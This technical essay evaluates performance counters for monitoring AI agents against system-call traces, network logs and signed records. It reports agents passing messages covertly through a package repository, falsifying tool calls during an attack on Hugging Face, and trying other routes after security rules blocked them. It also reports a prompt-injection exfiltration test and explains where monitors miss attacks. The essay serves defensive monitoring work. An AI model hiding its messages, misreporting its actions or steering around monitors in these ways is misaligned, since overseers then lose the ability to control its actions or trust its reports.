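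Small transfers can evade even monitors that capture much more information than counters do. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* describes OpenAI agents that exchanged messages through a software repository meant for downloading packages. A list of permitted destinations would not have caught this, because the repository was on the list. Catching it would take a rule that allowed only reading, along with a record of each operation and its result, which counters can't supply.

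Misuse of permission is also a problem for identity checks. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) reviewed the methods that services use to verify an agent and found that they authenticate its credentials but don't establish what it will do next. An agent with valid credentials can go beyond its instructions as soon as it passes the check. If a company lets an agent refund customers up to $100 and it refunds one customer $900, the host sends almost the same request as it would for a permitted refund.

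### Ordinary coding agents already trigger intruder alerts

Security software on ordinary computers has much more information than a counter monitor, yet it has trouble with agents. *When AI agents look like attackers*, from the security company Sophos, examines alerts from the company's customers over seven days in June 2026. On Windows machines, Sophos' software uses rules to look for behaviour typical of intruders, some of which block the action while others only record it.

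Sophos counted the machines on which activity started by AI agents had triggered these rules. Among the blocking rules, access to stored passwords and other credentials accounted for 56.2% of the total, and running suspicious commands or programs for 28.8%. Among the recording rules, evading security software accounted for 38.5%, and the kind of communication intruders use to control a machine for 34.0%.

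One common credential alert came from an add-on that lets coding agents operate a web browser. The add-on decrypted data saved by the browser, as a password thief would. Sophos judged the example almost certainly harmless but said the rule was right to block it.

In another example, OpenAI's Codex tried to download a Python installer from the official website. When a rule blocked its command, it tried variations and then switched to a different tool, which another rule blocked. According to Sophos, changing methods after a failure used to help distinguish a human intruder from a simple malicious script, but harmless agents now do it routinely.

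Sophos could not always tell what an agent was doing. In one case, Cursor, a coding tool, tried to add a script to the folder of programs that Windows runs at startup. The file's name suggested an ordinary application, but Sophos did not have the script's contents and could not confirm its purpose, and a cache-miss count would not have helped it do so.

These percentages show which rules agents triggered, but not how often. They don't include a false-positive rate or a comparison with human developers. Sophos calls the data a first look and says the shift in what counts as normal is not yet large.

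A separate review suggests how often such alerts reach an analyst. Sophos tagged 86 of its investigations between July 2025 and June 2026 as involving AI. It confirmed 34 as malicious activity and traced 25 to harmless developer tools. The other 27 only contained an AI-related keyword. Harmless tools therefore made up 42% of the 59 cases that actually involved AI. This isn't an error rate for all alerts, since most alerts probably never become investigations, and the malicious cases may not have involved hijacked agents.

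If command lines and file names leave this much doubt, instruction counts are very unlikely to resolve it. Knowing the task the user set usually does. AgentSight uses that information by matching the text sent to and from the model with kernel events, based on the processes involved, timing, and shared details such as file names.

Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on a coding agent that had to download and build a project. A hidden instruction on a web page told the agent to send a password file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 recorded events to 37, and a second language model correctly judged them inconsistent with the task. This was one staged attack, and the researchers did not report a false-positive rate. The evidence was a file name, a network address and the user's request, and performance counters record none of these. In separate tests, AgentSight slowed the agent's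 work by only 0.4% to 4.9%, so a counter monitor can't have a large advantage in speed.

### What could counters have added in the Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, about 700 agents in an OpenAI security test took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found falsified tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it examined.

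Of everything in this incident, a counter monitor would be most likely to catch the falsified calls, because the record differed from what the machine executed. If a transcript listed a brief file check while the machine ran an hour of heavy computation, the counts would not match the transcript. But METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, noticed only small-scale substitutions. Swapping one very short command for another would probably not have changed the counts enough to notice.

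METR also could not rule out larger substitutions that its search had missed. Independent counts might have helped the investigators decide which transcripts to read more closely, but only if someone had recorded the counts at the time, from outside the environment the agents could tamper with.

Counts alone would not have identified Hugging Face as the target, because the damage was on another company's machines. They also would not have revealed the agents' messages to each other or their reasons for joining the attack, which METR learned from messages and transcripts. Heavy processor use would not have been suspicious by itself, since the agents had been assigned to attack test software.

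### Checking the work instead of the intention

A monitor can be useful without inferring an agent's intention. It can test narrow claims about how much work a machine did, or when, such as "the test command ran on this host for about forty seconds" or "no heavy computation ran while the agent was waiting for the model". Counts depend directly on whether these claims are true, so they can be strong evidence for or against them.

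Suppose 2% of an agent's claims to have run the project's tests are false. When the tests do run, the monitor records fewer than one billion instructions only once in 1,000 runs, perhaps because the harness sent the work to another machine. When they don't run, 95% of readings are that low. A low reading therefore has a likelihood ratio of 950 (0.95 ÷ 0.001), which raises the probability of a false claim from 2% to about 95%. These figures are invented, and a real monitor would need a baseline from earlier runs.

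Engineers already use counts to test narrow claims about processors. Lindsay, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) did this in *CounterPoint* for the memory-management hardware of an older Intel processor. Mismatches between the counts and the expected design helped them find several undocumented features.

CounterPoint also suggests possible explanations for a mismatch, and an agent monitor would need to do something similar. A low count might mean that the agent never ran the tests, that the test program reused saved results, or that the counter was set up incorrectly. Checking a processor is easier in one respect, because its design stays the same and engineers can repeat the measurement, whereas an agent's session happens only once.

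Narrow checks would still miss most of the behaviours in the table above. An agent could run the tests exactly as it claimed and then email the salary spreadsheet to the wrong person. The monitor's report should therefore state the claim it checked, such as "the test command did its usual amount of work". If it reported only that the session had passed, an owner could easily conclude that the agent had done nothing wrong.

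## How could counters be checked against an agent's log?

A counter can help show whether an agent's host did much more or much less work than the log accounts for. An owner would predict how many instructions the logged tool calls should need and compare that prediction with the measured count. This consistency check is only a proposal. Engineers already use each of its parts, but nobody appears to have published a test of it on an agent. Hong combined most of the parts to study resource use, not to catch an attacker.

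### The procedure

1. Isolation: run the harness and its tools in a container or virtual machine that does nothing else.
2. Log: record when each tool call starts and ends, and copy each entry off the host immediately.
3. Count: count completed instructions for the whole container or virtual machine, from a place the agent's commands can't reach.
4. Clocks: put the log and the counts on the same timeline.
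5. Prediction: give each logged call a range of expected instructions, based on earlier runs of the same command.
6. Subtraction: work out how much of the count the log can't explain.
7. Inspection: send large differences to a person or another monitor.

For extra work, the subtraction is:

unexplained work ≥ counted instructions − highest expected background − highest expected total for the logged calls

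For missing work, the owner would subtract the count from the lowest expected total instead.

Isolating the agent makes the rest of the check much easier. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, ran each agent session in its own container and traced every process that descended from the first one. They tested this on 30 sessions, run three at a time, and none of the 8,240 recorded events went into the wrong session's log. The method doesn't cover agents built into a code editor or agents already running when tracing began. A container would also miss a job the agent hands to the host's scheduler, but a virtual machine with its own scheduler would include it.

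If the harness and the counter reader run on different machines, their clocks may disagree. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system of signed operating records that states a limit on how far its machines' clocks can differ, and a counter check needs a similar limit. Suppose the limit is 50 milliseconds and a core completes two billion instructions a second. The monitor could then assign up to 100 million instructions per busy core to the wrong side of a call's start time. That error hardly matters for a forty-second test run, but it could exceed the instruction count of an entire text search, so the monitor should check short neighbouring calls as a group.

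### Predicting a count

Wang and Karri (2015), in *Reusing Hardware Performance Counters to Detect and Identify Kernel Control-Flow Modifying Rootkits*, presented NumChecker, which looks for rootkits in a virtual machine's kernel by comparing event counts with predicted ones. Wang and Guo (2016), in *NumChecker*, explain that the host first runs a small test program in a clean virtual machine and counts events during each system call, which is a program's request to the kernel, for example to open a file. The host later runs the same program in the virtual machine being checked. A rootkit that has modified the system call changes the count, and a difference of more than 5% suggests tampering.

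NumChecker's test program repeats one system call 500 times with arguments the researchers chose. An agent's commands vary far more, so a 5% limit would be too tight for most of them. The test program might still be useful for checking the monitor itself. If the owner ran a small program every hour and already knew what its count should be, a wrong total could show that a counter had stopped or that someone had changed its settings.

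Adding up the upper limits for individual calls can also make the limit for a whole session too loose. Suppose each of 100 calls needs 5 billion instructions on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 billion. A limit of two standard deviations above the average is 6 billion for one call, or 600 billion when added up over all 100. But if the calls vary independently, the standard deviation of their total is only 0.5 × √100 = 5 billion, so the same rule gives a limit of 510 billion. In an average session, the first limit leaves room for about 100 billion hidden instructions and the second for about 10 billion. The second would cause false alarms, though, if all the counts rose together, for example because of a less efficient version of the tool.

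### An invented minute

In an example with invented numbers, an agent's log lists a single text search during one minute. Earlier runs suggest that background work on the machine takes 20 million instructions a second and the search at most 6 billion in total, but the counter records 60 billion for that minute.

| | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Background work (60 × 20 million) | 1.2 billion |
| The logged search, at most | 6 billion |
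| The most that the log can explain | 7.2 billion |
| Counted | 60 billion |
| Unexplained, at least | 52.8 billion |

On a core that completes two billion instructions a second, the unexplained work would take more than 26 seconds. This is a minimum because the calculation assumes the search used its full 6 billion instructions. If the search needed only 1 billion, 57.8 billion would be unexplained. The conclusion would also hold if the background work were five times the estimate, since 48 billion instructions would still be unexplained. Multiplexing error doesn't arise if one counter is used only for instructions.

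A remainder this large deserves a look, but it has many possible innocent causes.

| Possible cause | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The search tool built an index of the project on first use | One process read most of the project's files and wrote an index; the next search is much cheaper |
| The harness retried a failed search and logged only the last attempt | The same program started several times in a row |
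| The tool compiled some code before it ran | A compiler started, and new compiled files appeared |
| A code editor or virus scanner examined the files | The busy process did not descend from the harness |
| The log lost an entry | The log's sequence numbers have a gap |

The instruction count can't distinguish these causes from each other, or from a cryptocurrency miner. All the evidence in the right-hand column comes from other records.

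### What system-call and network records add

A system-call trace would usually be the first thing to check, because it identifies the programs that ran and the files they opened. Zheng and colleagues' AgentSight links those events to the model's instructions, so it can show which file a hijacked agent sent and where the file went. It copies the model's messages at the encryption library, where they are still readable, and searches for related events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of each reply.

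The links can also explain wasted work. In one of Zheng and colleagues' tests, an agent kept calling a web search with the wrong arguments and getting the same error. AgentSight's second language model identified the repeated error as the cause. Counters might have registered some repeated activity, but not the error message, which was in the text.

The links are not proof, however. A program that a command starts ten minutes later falls outside the time window, and AgentSight's records are only as trustworthy as the kernel that collects them.

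King and colleagues measured how much kernel records add to ordinary agent logs. They collected system-call traces and application records for 4,047 sessions. The application records included the user's request, the list of tools and the agent's transcript. Some sessions contained attacks, such as a tool that secretly read credentials. As in Tang and colleagues' tests, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

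| Type of attack | Application records | System-call trace | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly copying data into a log file | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Hostile text in a document the agent retrieves | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
| Steering the agent's preferences | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |

These are averages over ten detectors that had seen the same types of attack in training. For types absent from training, one common classifier scored 0.750 with the system-call trace and 0.850 with both sources. But the highest score on unseen types, 0.922, came from a small language model trained on system-call traces alone. A standard set of rules from Falco, a security tool for Linux servers, scored 0.572.

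The scores may favour the traces somewhat. King and colleagues counted a session as an attack only if its effect appeared in the recorded evidence, so an attack with no recorded effect did not count as a miss. Their results support combining records that contain different information, but they didn't collect performance counts, so the results don't show that a counter would add anything to these two.

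A network record from a router or firewall adds destinations, times and amounts of data. Encryption normally hides the contents, but an attacker who controls only the host can't edit the record. In the hypothetical minute, a large download from a package site would be consistent with compilation. Steady connections to a mining service would not fit any of the innocent explanations.

### What signed execution records add

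A signed record can show whether someone authorised an action and whether anyone has altered the record since. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) divides this job among several components. The model proposes an action. A gateway checks the proposal against a "contract", which sets out what the agent may do and for how long, then signs an approval or a refusal. The effector carries out approved actions and is the only component with the credentials to make lasting changes. A recorder signs an entry for each event. Each entry includes a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of the previous one, so editing, deleting or reordering entries later breaks the chain.

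In one example, the contract lets an agent look up a share price but the gateway blocks any attempt to place an order. If the record shows a trade resulting from a blocked request, the whole record is invalid. A checker could not distinguish the price lookup from the attempted order by their instruction counts.

Rhodes and Kang prove that if a record passes every check but breaks one of the design's guarantees, then someone has forged a signature, two different inputs have produced the same hash, or a practical assumption has failed. The most important assumption is that every lasting change has an entry. The checks can't detect a trade that nobody records. Giving credentials only to the effector makes unrecorded trades less likely, but a leaked password would defeat that protection. A design by He and Yu has the same limit, by their own account. Its signatures protect the records that the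 system accepted but don't reveal activity that it never recorded.

A large amount of computation that the log doesn't explain could therefore be a reason to suspect missing entries. It is an imperfect sign, because the log is assumed to cover lasting changes, while the counter measures computation. Someone with a leaked password could alter a database with one short request, which would add too little computation to notice. Hours of cryptocurrency mining might make no change that the log has to cover.

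Signed records would also make the counter check harder to fool. An attacker who can write to an ordinary log could explain away the extra 52.8 billion instructions by adding a false entry for a software build. With signed records, the false entry would need the gateway's approval.

The evidence for the design is still limited. Rhodes and Kang, who work at AlphaBitCore, tested a prototype on one machine. It rejected every altered record and every action that bypassed the gateway, in 10,000 trials of each, but they say that these rejections follow from how the system works. They also warn that a valid record doesn't make an action safe, because an agent can do something harmful and still produce a valid record if the contract allows it.

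### Dividing the work

| Question | Best record | What counters could add |
|---|---|---|
| What did the model ask for? | Harness log | Nothing |
| Which program ran, and which files did it use? | System-call trace, as in AgentSight | A warning that the trace may be false or incomplete |
| Where did the data go? | Network record from outside the host | Very little |
| Did someone authorise the action, and has the record changed? | Signed record, as in Proof of Execution | A reason to look for missing entries |
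| How much computation took place? | Performance counters | |

Suppose the trace for the invented minute lists an indexing process that read 40,000 project files, and the firewall recorded no unusual traffic. The owner can close the case and raise the expected count for a first search. If the trace instead lists only a brief search, it doesn't account for the 60 billion instructions the hypervisor counted. A tool might have done the work in memory without making system calls, which is the one route that Toyoda and colleagues say a kernel monitor can't observe. Or someone might have tampered with the kernel. The count would be most useful in this second case, because the trace alone would have looked normal.

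### Why most alarms would be false

Attacks are probably rare, so even a good detector's alarms are hard to trust. Suppose a detector catches every attack and wrongly flags 1.16% of harmless records, the rate in *ClawGuard*'s main test, and that one record in 10,000 contains an attack. Among 10,000 records, it would flag the one attack and about 116 harmless records, so only about one alarm in 117 would be real.

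With *b* as the share of records that contain an attack, the general formula is:

share of alarms that are real = (true-positive rate × *b*) ÷ (true-positive rate × *b* + false-positive rate × (1 − *b*))

| Records that contain an attack | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 47% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.85% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% |

If each record covers 20 seconds, as in *ClawGuard*, 10,000 records cover about 56 hours on one machine. The owner would get about 50 alarms a day, which would take more than eight hours to investigate at ten minutes each. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

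Nobody has measured the false-positive rate for a counter check on agents, and it could easily be higher than 1.16%.

### When a second check helps

A second check can remove many false alarms if it rarely flags the same harmless records as the first. Suppose that, like the first, it catches every attack and flags 1.16% of harmless records, and that the owner investigates only when both raise an alarm. If their false alarms are independent, both flag 0.0116 × 0.0116, or about 0.013%, of harmless records, which is 1.3 false alarms for each real one. The table applies the earlier formula for joint misses to false alarms.

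| Correlation between false alarms | False alarms from both checks per 10,000 records | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | 1 in 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 13 | 1 in 14 |
| 0.5 | 59 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 | 116 | 1 in 117 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between two checks' false alarms removes most of the benefit of combining them. For example, a large compilation would set off both a check for unexplained computation and a check for an unusual number of new processes. It would be better to combine the first check with one for connections to unfamiliar addresses, since most compilations don't make such connections, though one that downloads packages might.

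Requiring both checks to agree before raising an alarm also means missing more attacks. An owner worried about missed attacks would let either check raise an alarm, but needs checks that miss different attacks. In Toyoda and colleagues' analysis, five of the 15 paths bypass every control above the kernel. Adding more controls there gives more detail about the actions they already check but doesn't cover those five paths.

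The second check could be a language model that reads the session's records. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) notes that such monitors trade missed incidents against false alarms, and that sending them every event makes cost and delay grow with the amount of data. Sending only sessions with large remainders would be much cheaper, but it would miss a hijacked agent that emailed one confidential file, because that takes too little computation to leave a large remainder. The owner should also send a random sample of ordinary sessions and any session that touches sensitive files.

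### Setting limits and keeping them current

A system used in Google's data centres offers some guidance on setting limits for counter readings. *CPI2* (Zhang, Tune and colleagues, 2013) describes how the system detects when one program slows down another on the same machine. It measures cycles per instruction for each container and flags a reading more than two standard deviations above the program's average. About 5% of readings exceed that limit, so the system treats a program as abnormal only after at least three flags in five minutes.

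The system takes one reading a minute. If the readings were independent, the chance of three or more flags in five readings would be about 0.12%. The real rate is probably higher because one busy period can affect several readings in a row. The rule would suit a search for cryptocurrency mining, which lasts for hours, but would miss the invented minute. An agent monitor might therefore use a high limit for a single remainder and a lower one for an excess that persists.

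Google also had many examples of normal behaviour, which agent owners usually lack. At the time, 96% of the tasks on its clusters belonged to jobs with at least ten similar tasks. The system left out programs with fewer than five tasks or fewer than 100 readings per task. A script that an agent writes and runs once has no history. A monitor could give all new scripts one very wide range, or mark them as "no prediction" and rely on the system-call trace to check them.

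Limits go out of date when software changes. Zhang and colleagues kept separate averages for each type of processor and updated them every 24 hours, giving older data less weight. Automatic updates are riskier for security monitoring, because an attacker who adds a little work each day could slowly raise the limit. It is safer to replay recorded sessions after each change to the harness, its tools or the processor, and have someone approve the new ranges. Until then, the monitor should report its readings as uncalibrated.

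A detector can also depend on a detail of the harness that nobody noticed. One of King and colleagues' detectors scored 0.874 on unseen types of attack, but only 0.662 when they moved it to a different model and harness, even though its training had included those types of attack. They traced the drop to one measurement, the number of files in the temporary folder. The original harness always wrote some files there, while the new one left the folder untouched in 57% of sessions. Instruction counts could easily have similar problems, because frameworks launch programs so differently.

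### Is the check worth its cost?

Reading a few counters takes very little processor time. Zhang and colleagues report an overhead below 0.1%, but they counted for only ten seconds of each minute. An agent monitor would have to count continuously, because the 26 seconds of unexplained work could fall entirely within the other fifty seconds. AgentSight's slowdown was also small. Proof of Execution added about 2.7 milliseconds to each run, which was 66% of a very short task but 4.4% of a batch of 50.

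The largest cost is likely to be staff time, because someone has to build the baselines, renew them after updates and investigate the alarms. A simpler check is therefore worth trying first. Linux already records how much processor time each container uses. If the log lists only one short search but the container used 26 seconds of processor time, that is as suspicious as an unexpectedly high instruction count. Instruction counts allow tighter limits, but that may not matter when the discrepancy is this large.

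Counters add too little to justify the work for an agent that mostly browses the web, sends email or changes records on remote services, because its harmful actions barely use the host's processor. They also add little for a coding agent that constantly runs new scripts, or on a rented machine where the only readings come through the guest's own kernel. System-call traces and network records would be a better use of the effort in all these cases.

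The check makes more sense for an agent that runs the same few commands every night in its own virtual machine, on hardware the owner controls. The commands would have stable counts and the hypervisor could read them from outside the guest, so a long unlogged computation would stand out even if an attacker had taken over the guest's kernel.
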